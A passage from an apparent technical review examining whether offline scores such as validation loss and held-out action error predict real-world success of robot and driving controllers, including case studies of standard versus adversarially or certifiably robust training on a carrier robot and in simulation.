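Developers must also decide which checkpoint of a training run to use, and they usually choose the one with the lowest validation loss. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that this method can select a checkpoint that rarely succeeds, in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, often called robomimic after the software released with it. They tested checkpoints throughout training in simulation, with 50 rollouts each. On a task called Square, in which an arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, averaged over three seeds, while the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer between them, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%.

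Taking the best of 40 noisy results exaggerates the best success rate, perhaps by ten percentage points, but that is a small part of the 78-point gap. A shortage of validation data was not the cause either, since Mandlekar and colleagues set aside 30% of the demonstrations for these runs. The loss typically reached its minimum within the first 300 of 2,000 rounds of training. It then rose, often substantially, while the success rate kept climbing.

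The type of loss may explain part of this. These networks output a probability distribution over actions, and the loss is low when the demonstrated action has a high probability. As a network becomes more confident, its distribution narrows, and the penalty for a small error grows even if the preferred action has improved. In the rollouts, Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned widths with a tiny fixed one, so the loss penalised widths that had almost no effect on the robot.

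Many newer controllers have a similar problem. Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 produce actions by starting from random noise and turning it into a movement in several steps. Their loss measures how well the network repairs demonstrations corrupted by noise, averaged over all levels of corruption, rather than the error of the action that finally reaches the arm. Cowling calculated both the loss and the action error for 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs. In every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run, the held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training, and then rose two- to fivefold. Over the same period, the held-out action error stayed about level with small datasets and fell by up to 29% with large ones. Stopping at the lowest loss would have missed this improvement. The two measures agreed for ACT, a smaller controller whose loss is itself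 an error in the predicted actions.

Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so these curves cannot show whether success rose as action error fell. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) provides a little evidence that it can. The team set up a robot arm on which other laboratories can have their controllers tested. They scored checkpoints of a cloned controller on 100 held-out recordings and ran four of those checkpoints on the arm. The reward, which was the weight of material the arm scooped or poured, rose as the squared error in the joint angles and gripper position fell. A checkpoint that had been trained for too long had a higher error and a clearly lower reward.

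This agreement is useful because the checkpoints came from the same kind of controller at different stages of training, so differences in design cannot explain it. But there were only four checkpoints, and Zhou and colleagues recommend using the offline scores as a sanity check before a real test. A controller may also still be improving when its validation loss is flat. Cowling cites an earlier experiment in which ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%.

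### Counting demonstrations works as well

Cowling's main question was whether held-out action error predicts success on a real arm. The rollouts came from a companion study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026). For that study, Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. Two red balls lay beside the green one as distractors. The comparison with held-out error covers 82 checkpoints and 930 rollouts.

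Training on more demonstrations improved both rollout success and error on held-out demonstrations. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 200 reduced held-out error by 31 to 40%, depending on the controller. One reason is that the larger training sets covered the table more densely. The median distance from a ball in a held-out demonstration to the nearest ball in a training demonstration fell from 19 to 5 millimetres.

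This creates a correlation between error and success even if the error contains no other information about a controller. To see how large that correlation would be, Cowling simulated the results 5,000 times, with each checkpoint's chance of success depending only on its number of demonstrations. Cowling also calculated the correlation among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, where the amount of data cannot affect it.

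| Controller | Checkpoints | Correlation of error with success | Expected from the amount of data alone | Correlation among checkpoints with the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

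The number of demonstrations predicts ACT's success as well as error on held-out data does, and counting them requires no such data. This weakens the support that ACT's correlation of −0.88 gives to offline testing. The same is true of the other controllers, whose correlations all lie well within the range that the simulations produced.

The small number of rollouts weakens the evidence in the last column. Most checkpoints had only ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each success rate. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the results differed by two successes in ten on average. That much noise would hide a moderate correlation. For ACT, there may have been no real differences to predict, since success varied between seeds no more than chance would produce. The SmolVLA result is more informative because its seeds did differ in success by more than chance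 (p = 0.04), and held-out error did not track those differences.

Loss on the training demonstrations is even less suitable for comparing controllers trained on different amounts of data. A network can fit 12 demonstrations almost perfectly, so the controllers with the lowest training loss succeeded least often. For ACT, the correlation between training loss and success was +0.86.

### A ranking that points the wrong way

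Developers also use held-out error to compare different kinds of controller. In Cowling's study, this would have led them to choose the wrong one. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success across the table's five rows was +0.90, meaning that rows with higher error tended to have higher success. Diffusion Policy trained on the full demonstrations had the lowest error in the study, but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data.

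The sign of the correlation is striking, but it comes from only five controllers, two of which are versions of Diffusion Policy. Five controllers can be ranked in 120 ways, and ten of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction. A score unrelated to success would therefore show a correlation this strong one time in twelve.

A more serious problem is that Cowling scored the controllers over different lengths of time. Each controller's error was averaged over the steps between one plan and the next, which is 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. At 30 steps a second, ACT had to predict more than three seconds ahead and Diffusion Policy less than one. Errors grow with distance into the future, so ACT would probably have a higher error than Diffusion Policy even if both predicted the next second equally well. Scoring every controller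 over its first 24 steps would remove this difference, and Cowling lists this as future work.

SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only pair with equal horizons. Their errors differ by less than 3%, so it is more accurate to call them tied. Cowling counts them as another case of the wrong order because SmolVLA had slightly lower error and a much lower success rate, but a tie does not show that higher error predicts success.

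The study also covers only one task, on one arm, with demonstrations from one operator. Every controller of a given kind trained for the same number of steps, so training used each frame about 17 times as often with 12 demonstrations as with 200. Other tasks or longer training could change the ranking.

### Arms that never start

The most common failure in Cowling's rollouts was that the arm never left its rest pose, which Cowling calls initiation failure. This happened in 96% of rollouts with Diffusion Policy trained on the full demonstrations and in 47% with SmolVLA, but never with ACT or π0.5.

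Held-out demonstrations do not contain this failure, and scoring a controller on them can even reward it. The operator usually waited a few seconds before moving, so a controller that never moves gets every frame from that wait right. Cowling compares this to a known problem with cloned driving models. In recordings, a car that is standing still usually stays still in the next frame, so a network can learn to keep the car still because it is already stopped.

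To test this explanation, Cowling removed the idle start from every demonstration (a median of 2.8 seconds) and trained Diffusion Policy again. In matched comparisons, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. The held-out scores gave no sign of this tenfold improvement and became slightly worse, although they are not strictly comparable because the shortened recordings contain different frames.

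Lighting also contributed. To test robustness, Cowling ran the main rollouts in a dimmer room than the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy trained on the full demonstrations started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light, using the same checkpoints. SmolVLA changed little, from 32 to 36 of 50. Part of Diffusion Policy's failure was therefore due to the change in lighting. Held-out recordings made in the original light could not have revealed this, however many there were.

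Small changes in training may matter too. Cowling retrained two of the Diffusion Policy controllers while keeping a running average of the weights, which Block and colleagues had found to remedy unstable checkpoints. The averaged controllers started in 12 of 20 rollouts, against 2 of 20 for the originals. Across all eleven pairs that Cowling compared this way, held-out error differed by at most 1.5% within each pair. Only two of the pairs were Diffusion Policy controllers, tested on different days, so the improvement could also come from ordinary variation between training runs.

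Held-out error predicted success much better once the arm was moving. For SmolVLA, it correlated at only −0.18 with the share of rollouts that started, but at −0.81 with success among those that did. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of started rollouts and π0.5 in 73%, in line with their nearly equal errors. This is the study's most favourable result for offline testing. However, Cowling did not repeat the check for the amount of data here. More demonstrations probably improve both the error and the success of started rollouts, so the −0.81 may have the same explanation as ACT's −0.88.

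### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Some driving benchmarks drop the comparison with the expert's commands and score what would happen if the car carried out its plan. NAVSIM is one of them. The controller plans the next four seconds from a recorded scene of real traffic, and software then moves the car along the plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

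NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. A plan can get full marks even if it passes an obstacle on the other side from the human driver, but it gets zero if it leaves the road, however close it is to the human's path on average.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with closed-loop driving scores from Bench2Drive in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Across the eight methods that had both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90. Higher is better on both scales, so a positive correlation is good. For seven methods, they also tested an older measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, and found no reliable correlation with closed-loop driving. UniAD had the smallest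 distance of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. This agrees with *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, which concludes that such distances alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

With eight methods, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect. Repeated Bench2Drive runs of the same model also differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between several neighbouring methods in the ranking.

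The comparison is also less direct than Cowling's. NAVSIM uses recordings of real roads and Bench2Drive uses a simulator, so developers normally train a separate network for each. The correlation shows that methods which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, possibly because newer methods have better components and more training. Wang and colleagues point out that the eight methods differ in their image networks, sensors and training data. They also cite work at Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found a regular relationship between offline loss and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but the relationship did not hold across families.

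Even among these eight methods, the NAVSIM ranking did not fully match the closed-loop ranking. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because they say the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, while the collision score reached only 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little variation to predict from.

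Another kind of offline test has models answer questions about a scene. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests 15 vision-language models on questions such as how far away an object is or what a pedestrian will do next, and then in 100 closed-loop scenarios. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for questions about a single moment, 0.60 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about the future. However, none of the models drove well. The best averaged 12.6 and nine scored below 1.3, so much of the ranking depends on differences between very poor drivers.

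The same study includes an experiment, which can show more than a correlation. One of the models was trained further on the types of question it had answered worst, and its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 without any training on the driving scenarios. Training on any one of three different groups of questions raised the score to between 4.6 and 5.2. These similar gains suggest that extra training on driving scenes may have helped whatever the questions were, and the experiment had no control group to rule this out.

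### What offline scores are good for

Held-out error is good for detecting training problems, such as a faulty recipe or the wrong list of demonstrations. Cowling recommends it for this and for deciding when to stop training, provided that developers use the error of the final actions and not the loss. The four checkpoints that Zhou and colleagues tested provide limited evidence for this use. Success may keep rising after the error levels off, so it is safer to keep several late checkpoints and test them on the robot.

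Error on recorded data can also help to narrow down close variants of one controller, especially if the recordings include recoveries from mistakes. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) presents a score that counts only errors that matter for the task, and reports that it agrees better with rollouts than ordinary squared error does, both in simulation and on real robots. The method suits short tasks and consistently collected demonstrations, but it can still penalise a controller that solves the task in a way no demonstrator did.

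The evidence is against relying on held-out error to choose between seeds or different families of controller. Comparing standard with robust training is at least as difficult. Most of the agreement between held-out error and success in Cowling's study came from differences in the amount of training data, but standard and robust controllers normally learn from the same demonstrations. Robust training may also raise the error on ordinary recordings while improving the controller, as the altered images did for Codevilla and colleagues. None of these studies included adversarial or certified training, so it is unknown how well held-out error predicts success for controllers trained in those ways.

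Developers can build offline tests for particular failures once they know about them. After an arm failed to move in hundreds of rollouts, Cowling suggested showing each controller the opening frames of a demonstration, before the arm starts moving, and checking whether its predicted commands would move the arm within a second.

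## A physical case study: one robot, seven fixed scenarios

None of those correlation studies covers adversarial or certified training, but Lechner and colleagues tested both on a physical robot in 2021. They trained the robot's two networks with standard training and with increasingly strict robust training, then tested every network in seven fixed scenarios. Standard training performed best. Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), gives a fuller account, and some details that matter for judging the result appear only there.

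### The robot and its two networks

The robot is a four-wheeled carrier with a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR), which measures distances in a horizontal plane. An operator switches it on with a gesture and walks off, and the robot follows, facing the operator from about a metre away. Another gesture switches it off.

The gesture network classifies each camera image as "enable", "disable" or "idle". An "enable" image switches the following mode on, a "disable" image switches it off, and an "idle" image, in which the operator gives no command, changes nothing. A single image misread as "enable" can therefore set the robot moving, and it keeps going until the network detects a "disable" gesture. Lechner and colleagues started from ResNet50, a network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on 1,825 gesture images.

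Once the robot is on, the network for following the operator controls the motors. It receives 541 distances from the scanner, has to find the pattern of the operator's feet, and chooses one of seven commands: stay, or move forward or backward, either straight, to the left or to the right. The network is small, with about 361,000 parameters. It was trained on 2,705 labelled scans and validated on another 570.

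### What the robust networks had to guarantee

For the gesture network, robust training meant adversarial training using the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation budget of 1 or 2 colour levels out of 256. The network for following received safety-domain training, which prescribes outputs in protected regions, as set out in the theory above. Here the regions express the single rule that the robot must not drive forward when something is right in front of it.

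Lechner and colleagues defined four levels of strictness. Level 0 has no regions and is standard training. Level 1 has about 240 regions, one for each ray $i$ in the middle part of the scan:

$$D_i = \{x : 0 \le x_j \le 0.2 \text{ for } j = i-1,\, i,\, i+1, \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x_j \le 3 \text{ for all other } j\}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the distance in metres along ray $j$. If three neighbouring rays each measure 20 centimetres or less, and every other ray measures up to 3 metres, the network must choose "stay" or one of the three backward commands. At level 2, a single short reading rules out driving forward. Level 3 also lets the other readings go up to 4 metres. The regions at each level contain those of the level below, so the network has to obey the rule in more situations. Training used interval bound propagation, so the result is a proof about every scan in the regions.

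This requirement is far stricter than the one on the gesture network. A budget of 2 allows each colour value to change by less than 1% of its range, whereas almost every reading in a protected region can take any value up to 3 metres.

The stricter levels also add little physical protection. The rays of this type of scanner are typically half a degree apart, so three neighbouring rays at 20 centimetres span less than 4 millimetres. Level 1 therefore already covers legs, boxes and table legs, and level 2 adds little except wires and stray readings. The proof also has a more serious gap. If one ray measures more than 3 metres, perhaps through an open door, the scan lies outside the regions of levels 1 and 2, even if a box is 10 centimetres ahead. Unless the software caps long readings, the thesis goes too far in saying these networks are guaranteed never to drive the robot into an obstacle.

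### The scenarios and the scores

In each of the seven scenarios, the operator walked a set path and the robot had to keep up. The paths led across plain floor, around boxes, out of a corner, through a gate, around a table, into a parking space called the garage, and along a narrow hallway. A network passed if the robot manoeuvred correctly along the whole path.

The gesture scenarios were sequences of commands, some under conditions absent from the training images. Lechner and colleagues counted harmful misreadings, those that switched the robot on or off without a command from the operator.

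| Gesture scenario | Standard | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on, lead forwards, switch off, then the same backwards | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with the operator in a surgical mask | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot facing direct sunlight | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Operator moves about but gives no command | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Robot starts under a desk, with a limited view | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial lighting (two scenarios) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
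| Total | 2 | 2 | 18 |

This count leaves out some important mistakes. If the network misses a "disable" gesture, the robot keeps driving, but the score doesn't change because nothing has switched without a command. A network that classified every image as "idle" would get a perfect score of zero.

### Accuracy beside the scenario results

The next table shows the totals and accuracy for both networks. For the two adversarially trained gesture networks, training accuracy means accuracy on attacked training images.

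| Network and training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Result in seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following, standard | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 passed |
| Following, level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 passed |
| Following, level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 passed |
| Following, level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 passed |
| Gesture, standard | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 harmful misreadings |
| Gesture, ε = 1 | 52.0% (attacked) | 92.8% | 2 harmful misreadings |
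| Gesture, ε = 2 | 32.5% (attacked) | 71.9% | 18 harmful misreadings |

Validation accuracy ranked the four following networks in the same order as the scenarios did, so a developer who chose by it would have picked the best one. Held-out error was a worse guide in several of the studies above. The agreement here may be partly luck, though. When Lechner later retrained a network of this size with five seeds per level, validation accuracy averaged 75.1% at level 1 and 76.3% at level 2, with a spread of about three points at each, so the two levels are indistinguishable on this measure.

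Validation accuracy did not show how much a given loss would matter on the robot. The gesture network lost 5.6 points between the standard version and $\varepsilon = 1$, but the number of harmful misreadings stayed at two. The following network lost 7.9 points between standard training and level 1 and failed two scenarios that it had passed before. The contrast is even stronger in relative terms, because the gesture network's error rate more than quadrupled (from 1.6% to 7.2%) without adding harmful misreadings, while the following network's rose by half (from 15.3% to 23.2%).

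One likely reason is that many gesture errors don't affect the count. Reading "enable" when the robot is already on changes nothing, and overlooked commands don't enter the score. The network that handles following has no such protection, because each of its outputs goes to the motors. In their 2022 paper, Lechner and colleagues concluded from these trials that acceptable performance requires a validation accuracy above 90% for gestures and above 80% for following. The trials support these limits only loosely, since they include no gesture network between 71.9% and 92.8% and no following network between 76.8% and 84.7%.

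The level 3 network could hardly follow anybody, even though its accuracy on validation scans was 53.2%. It probably drove forward very rarely, which would explain why it failed even on plain floor. The scans are spread evenly over the seven commands, three of which drive the robot forward, so a network that never drove forward but got everything else right would score four sevenths, or 57.1%. The level 3 network's training accuracy was 57.3%. A single average can hide this kind of failure, but accuracy broken down by command would have revealed it without a test on the robot.

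### Did robustness cause the loss?

Level 1 had a higher training accuracy than standard training, 99.7% against 98.8%. This counts against the explanation that a network with limited capacity must sacrifice ordinary examples to satisfy the safety rule, because this network satisfied the rule and still fitted the ordinary examples almost perfectly. It did worse only on new scans, and the gap between training and validation accuracy was 23 points, compared with 14 for standard training.

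The thesis suggests another possible cause. The standard network trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and the safety-domain networks for 2,000. A network that sees 2,705 scans 2,000 times could easily memorise them, with or without a safety rule. Separating the two causes would require training a standard network for 2,000 epochs or using validation data to choose the best stopping point for each network. Without such a control, the two scenarios lost at level 1 could be due to the rule, the longer training or both.

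The gesture comparison has a different problem, which is that adversarial training had barely worked. Under attack with a budget of 2, the network trained for that budget classified 32.5% of its own training images correctly. Always answering "idle" would have been right for about 45% of them under any attack. The robot trials therefore compared an accurate network with one that was neither accurate nor robust. Lechner and colleagues concluded that current methods could not make an image classifier robust in a meaningful way for robot learning. But when Lechner retrained the same type of network differently, it classified 96.0% of validation images correctly under an attack of the same strength.

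The original validation images were probably too similar to the training images to show a difference between the retrained networks that would matter on the robot. The networks' clean validation accuracy was almost the same at budgets of 0, 1 and 2 (99.5%, 99.0% and 98.7%), but their accuracy on images taken at another time and place was 93.5%, 86.1% and 76.0%.

### What the nested failures locate

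The level 1 network failed on the boxes and the narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed on these and the gate, and the level 3 network failed in every scenario. Lechner and colleagues observed that the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, and took this as a sign of conditional errors near the edges of the protected regions. They interpreted the gesture misreadings, which occurred in all seven scenarios at $\varepsilon = 2$, as transient errors.

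This fits the geometry of the safety rule. In a hallway or gate, or among boxes, the right command is often "forward" although some readings are short. These scans resemble the ones for which training forbids "forward", so the network has to learn where the boundary lies. If it sets the boundary too far out, the robot does not enter passages that are wide enough. The rule always permits backward commands, so it does not discourage them. The hallway result in particular matches TechTalks' description of a network that became too defensive and avoided harmless situations.

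The nesting alone is weak evidence for this account. If level 1 had failed two scenarios at random and level 2 had failed three, both level 1 failures would be among the level 2 failures one time in seven. Level 3 adds nothing, since it failed every scenario. The pattern would also arise if boxes and hallways were the hardest paths, so that any weaker network failed there first. A table, a corner and a parking space also put objects close to the robot, and levels 1 and 2 passed all three.

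All the failures happened in forward motion, which is more specific evidence, but how much it counts depends on how much of the driving was backward, and the published results don't include that. Scan recordings from the moments of failure would show whether the network misapplied the rule. If the nearest object in front was 30 centimetres away, the network had extended the rule beyond its limits. If it was 15 centimetres away, the network was following the rule, and the rule was too strict for the hallway.

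### One network and one result per cell

The study produced 49 scenario results, 28 for the following networks and 21 for the gesture networks. Each result is a single published outcome from the one network trained for that setting. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions a repeated run or a second training seed in the physical trials. The thesis uses five seeds only in later tests on recorded data.

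Each cell records only one outcome, so the results don't control for two kinds of chance. The same network might have done differently on another attempt at the hallway, and so might another network trained with the same recipe. With seven scenarios, chance could easily produce the difference between 7 and 5 passes. It could not easily produce the drop from 7 to 0, or probably the rise from 2 to 18 harmful misreadings, although one bad seed could still be responsible for either.

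The scenarios also varied more than they would in a simulator. The person who walked the paths and made the gestures would have stood and moved a little differently each time, and sunlight changes over an afternoon. Lechner and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the operator from knowing which network was running, and an operator who knows may unintentionally slow down for a struggling robot.

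Scoring a whole path as pass or fail also leaves out how the run ended. A robot that stops at the entrance to a hallway and one that hits a box both fail, but only the second is dangerous.

### A test that could show only the cost

Lechner and colleagues constructed a scan with a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot for which the standard following network's output was "forward". The networks at levels 1 to 3 are guaranteed not to make this error on scans in their protected regions. The researchers also made a gesture network read a stop command as a start command by changing each pixel value by at most 2 colour levels.

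No scenario contained either input. The following scenarios tested whether the robot would drive where driving was right. Since the standard network passed all seven, a robust network could at best tie, however many collisions it might prevent elsewhere. This is a fault in the design of the scenario set, because a set that includes only situations in which caution is unnecessary can only favour the less cautious controller or show no difference.

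The gesture scenarios were somewhat broader and included natural changes that adversarial training could have helped with, namely a mask, direct sunlight and artificial lighting. But the network trained with $\varepsilon = 2$ made eight harmful misreadings in those scenarios, while the standard network made none. This is evidence, from one network of each kind, that training against tiny computed changes does not carry over to ordinary changes in appearance. It does not show how the networks would perform under an attack, which is what the training was for.

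Lechner told TechTalks that the standard network was never observed to crash the robot, and that this calls the purpose of adversarial training into question. He has a point about priorities, because a defence against inputs that never occur is useless. But seven scenarios, none with an obstacle that required the robot to stop, cannot establish how often such inputs occur.

If the scenarios lost at level 1 ended in harmless stops, and one collision is as bad as a hundred such stops, even rare collisions would matter. Level 1 added stops in two of seven runs, so by this rough calculation it would be worth using if it prevented a collision in at least one run in 350. Nobody could detect a risk that small by driving seven paths once, so testers have to create the dangerous situations on purpose.

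### A scenario set for both sides

Car regulators already test for both missed and unnecessary braking. The US Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal for automatic emergency braking requires cars to brake for stopped vehicles and pedestrians. It also includes two false-activation scenarios, in which the car should not brake when it drives over a steel trench plate (a cover for a hole in the road that can look like an obstacle to radar) or passes between two vehicles. The final rule from NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, kept test procedures for both required braking and false activation, so a car can't pass by never braking or by braking for everything.

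For the carrier robot, each existing path could have a counterpart that looks similar but requires a stop:

- The operator walks down the narrow hallway, and in the second version a foam block stands in the robot's way.
- The operator leads the robot through the gate, and in the second version steps over a closed barrier and walks on.
- The operator crosses plain floor, and in the second version another person steps in between, 20 centimetres from the robot.
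- The robot starts in the open, and in the second version with a large soft object 10 centimetres in front of it.

Testers would report results separately for scenarios that require a stop and scenarios that require driving, because a network that always chose "stay" would pass all of the first and fail all of the second. The level 3 network might come close to this. For the gesture network, testers should count overlooked "disable" commands as well as unwanted switching.

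These obstacles are natural, and the standard network might stop for all of them. To test the computed inputs too, software could alter the live scan or camera image just before the network receives it, while the robot faces something soft. The attack then has to be computed separately for each network, within the same perturbation budget. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to protect vision-language-action models against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns designed to mislead a network. On a set of long simulated tasks, patches designed against the original controller reduced its success to 10.0%, while the protected controller succeeded in 79.4% of rollouts with the same patches. New patches designed against the protected controller reduced its success to 46.6%. The protection was still useful, but testing both controllers with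 the same patches would have greatly overstated its benefit. On a real arm with printed patches, the protection raised average success from 20.3% to 45.8%.

Training a controller for robustness can make it worse under ordinary conditions but better under disturbance. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) reports this for a vision-language-action model on a real arm, with ten rollouts per task and condition. Under ordinary conditions, the original model succeeded in 18 of 20 rollouts and the robustly trained one in 16. Under five disturbances, including a rotated image and meaningless text added to the instruction, the original succeeded in 31 of 100 rollouts and the robustly trained one in 66. Testing only under ordinary conditions would have favoured the original model and missed the much larger gain under disturbance.

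Seven paths without a dangerous obstacle could not reveal the benefit of robust training, but a test can also miss its drawbacks. In the real-arm tests of *RobustVLA* (2025), every method succeeded in 100% of undisturbed rollouts, so those rollouts could not reveal a small loss of performance from robust training. The robust method was far ahead once the testers interfered with the motor calibration and the communication with the arm.

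## Simulated comparisons of standard and robust training

The 2021 robot trials tested one network per training method, with one attempt per path. It is easy to test more networks and make more attempts in a simulator. For a 2022 study, revised in 2023, Lechner and colleagues trained driving networks at nine perturbation budgets, from 0 (standard training) to 8, and tested each network on 400 simulated drives. They wanted to know whether newer techniques had overturned their earlier conclusion that adversarial training was not ready for robots.

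### 400 drives per network

The driving network receives a camera image and predicts the curvature of the road ahead. Lechner and colleagues trained it on recordings of a human driving around a test track in summer and winter, then let it steer in VISTA, a simulator that works from recorded road data. Half of the 400 simulated drives used new summer and winter recordings, and the rest used autumn and night recordings, which were not in the training data. A drive counted as a crash if the car left the road.

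They tried five techniques that other researchers had proposed for reducing the cost of adversarial training:

- a larger network, with 7.7 million parameters instead of 440,000
- a smoother activation function, which is the function that each unit of the network applies to its input
- stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights
- adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights during training as well as its inputs
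- a vision transformer, a type of network that splits the image into patches and learns how they relate to each other

Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. Under adversarial training, the larger network and the vision transformer drove safely at larger perturbation budgets than the basic network, and stronger weight decay helped at small budgets. No design drove safely at the largest budgets. Adversarial training also made every design drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Standard training gave the best driving across all four conditions.

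The autumn result counts heavily against adversarial training, because developers might hope it would help with disturbances like a change of season. There was some earlier evidence of this in the 2021 trials, where the gesture network did badly in sunlight and with a masked operator, but it came from a single network.

Lechner and colleagues report no repeated training seeds for the driving experiment, and 400 drives measure one network precisely without showing how another trained the same way would perform. The range of designs partly makes up for this, since chance is unlikely to make one design after another worse at high budgets. A more basic limit is that the drives, like the seven physical scenarios, did not include adversarial attacks, the computed image changes that adversarial training is meant to withstand.

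### Most of the 456 networks never drove

Of the study's 456 models, 210 classify gestures and 240 choose commands from laser scans, so at least 450 never controlled a robot, even a simulated one. Lechner and colleagues judged them by accuracy on recorded data, a kind of score that the robot trials had given reason to doubt. They set minimums of 90% for gestures and 80% for following, which they had inferred from the 2021 trials.

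For gestures, the paper gives 90% as the requirement but later describes 80% as acceptable. It covers six networks, each trained with standard training and with six versions of adversarial training, and averages the results over five seeds for each combination. Two of the six standard combinations and none of the 36 adversarial ones pass at 90%, while all six standard combinations and 13 of the adversarial ones pass at 80%.

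The physical trials do not show which value is right. The best adversarially trained gesture network (89.9%) and the best network with a safety guarantee (78.7%) both have accuracies in ranges that those trials did not test, so it is unknown whether they would work on the robot. The new gesture scores also come from 459 newly collected images that are harder than the original validation images, so a network that gets 89% of them right could well exceed 90% on the original ones.

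One of the theoretical results behind this technique is that a network needs at least $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ examples smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each example. For the laser task, with 2,705 scans of 541 distances each, that is about 1.5 million parameters. At the mildest safety level, validation accuracy rose from 75.1% with 360,000 parameters to 78.6% with 1.4 million, but only to 78.7% with 5.7 million. The best standard network scored 85.7%, so the larger networks closed only about a third of the gap. More parameters seem to have helped up to about the predicted size, although the spread between seeds was around three points.

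### The choice of baseline

On the gesture task, the verdict on adversarial training depends on which standard network serves as the baseline:

| Network and training | Correct on new, unaltered images | Correct on validation images under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest vision transformer, standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest vision transformer, adversarial with weight perturbation, budget 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |
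| Smallest vision transformer, standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained transformer did better in both columns than the same network trained normally. On unaltered images, it scored 5.2 points lower than the best standard network of any size and made almost twice as many mistakes. Its three-point lead over its standard version could be due to chance, since each figure averages five seeds with a spread of two to three points. The 5.2-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, although picking the best of six standard networks makes the baseline look slightly better than it is.

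Both comparisons are legitimate. To find out what adversarial training does to a network, a researcher has to keep the network the same. A developer who has to install something should compare the best network from each method, because nobody is obliged to use a large transformer. For the developer, the answer then depends on how likely an attack is. Going by the table, the robust transformer would read more images correctly if attacks affected more than about one image in 18. (This is a rough figure, because the two columns come from different images.)

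Even the comparison within one network may be unfair to standard training. The largest transformer has 304 million parameters and was trained on about 1,800 images, so its standard version probably overfitted. Adversarial training with a budget of only 1 raised its accuracy on new images from 85.9% to 89.9%, which suggests that the altered images reduced overfitting. Ordinary changes to the training images, such as crops and shifts, might have done the same.

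Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That doesn't fit their results for the largest transformer, which gained 69 points under attack and lost nothing on unaltered images. The driving results support the narrower conclusion that adversarial training on images made these cars drive worse when they weren't under attack.

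### An adversary that pushes the robot

An adversary can also act on the robot's body. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method known as RARL, in which two networks train against each other in simulation. One controls a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker. The other applies forces to it, for example to the feet, and receives the negative of the controller's reward. The training aims for

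$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the controller, $\nu$ is the adversary, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a^1_t$ and $a^2_t$ are their actions. The two take turns, so that each trains for a while against a fixed opponent. Unlike an attack on a recorded image, a push changes the states that follow, and the controller can practise recovering from it.

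Pinto and colleagues measured total reward, not success. Without any disturbance, their best controllers scored as follows:

| Simulated body | Standard training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
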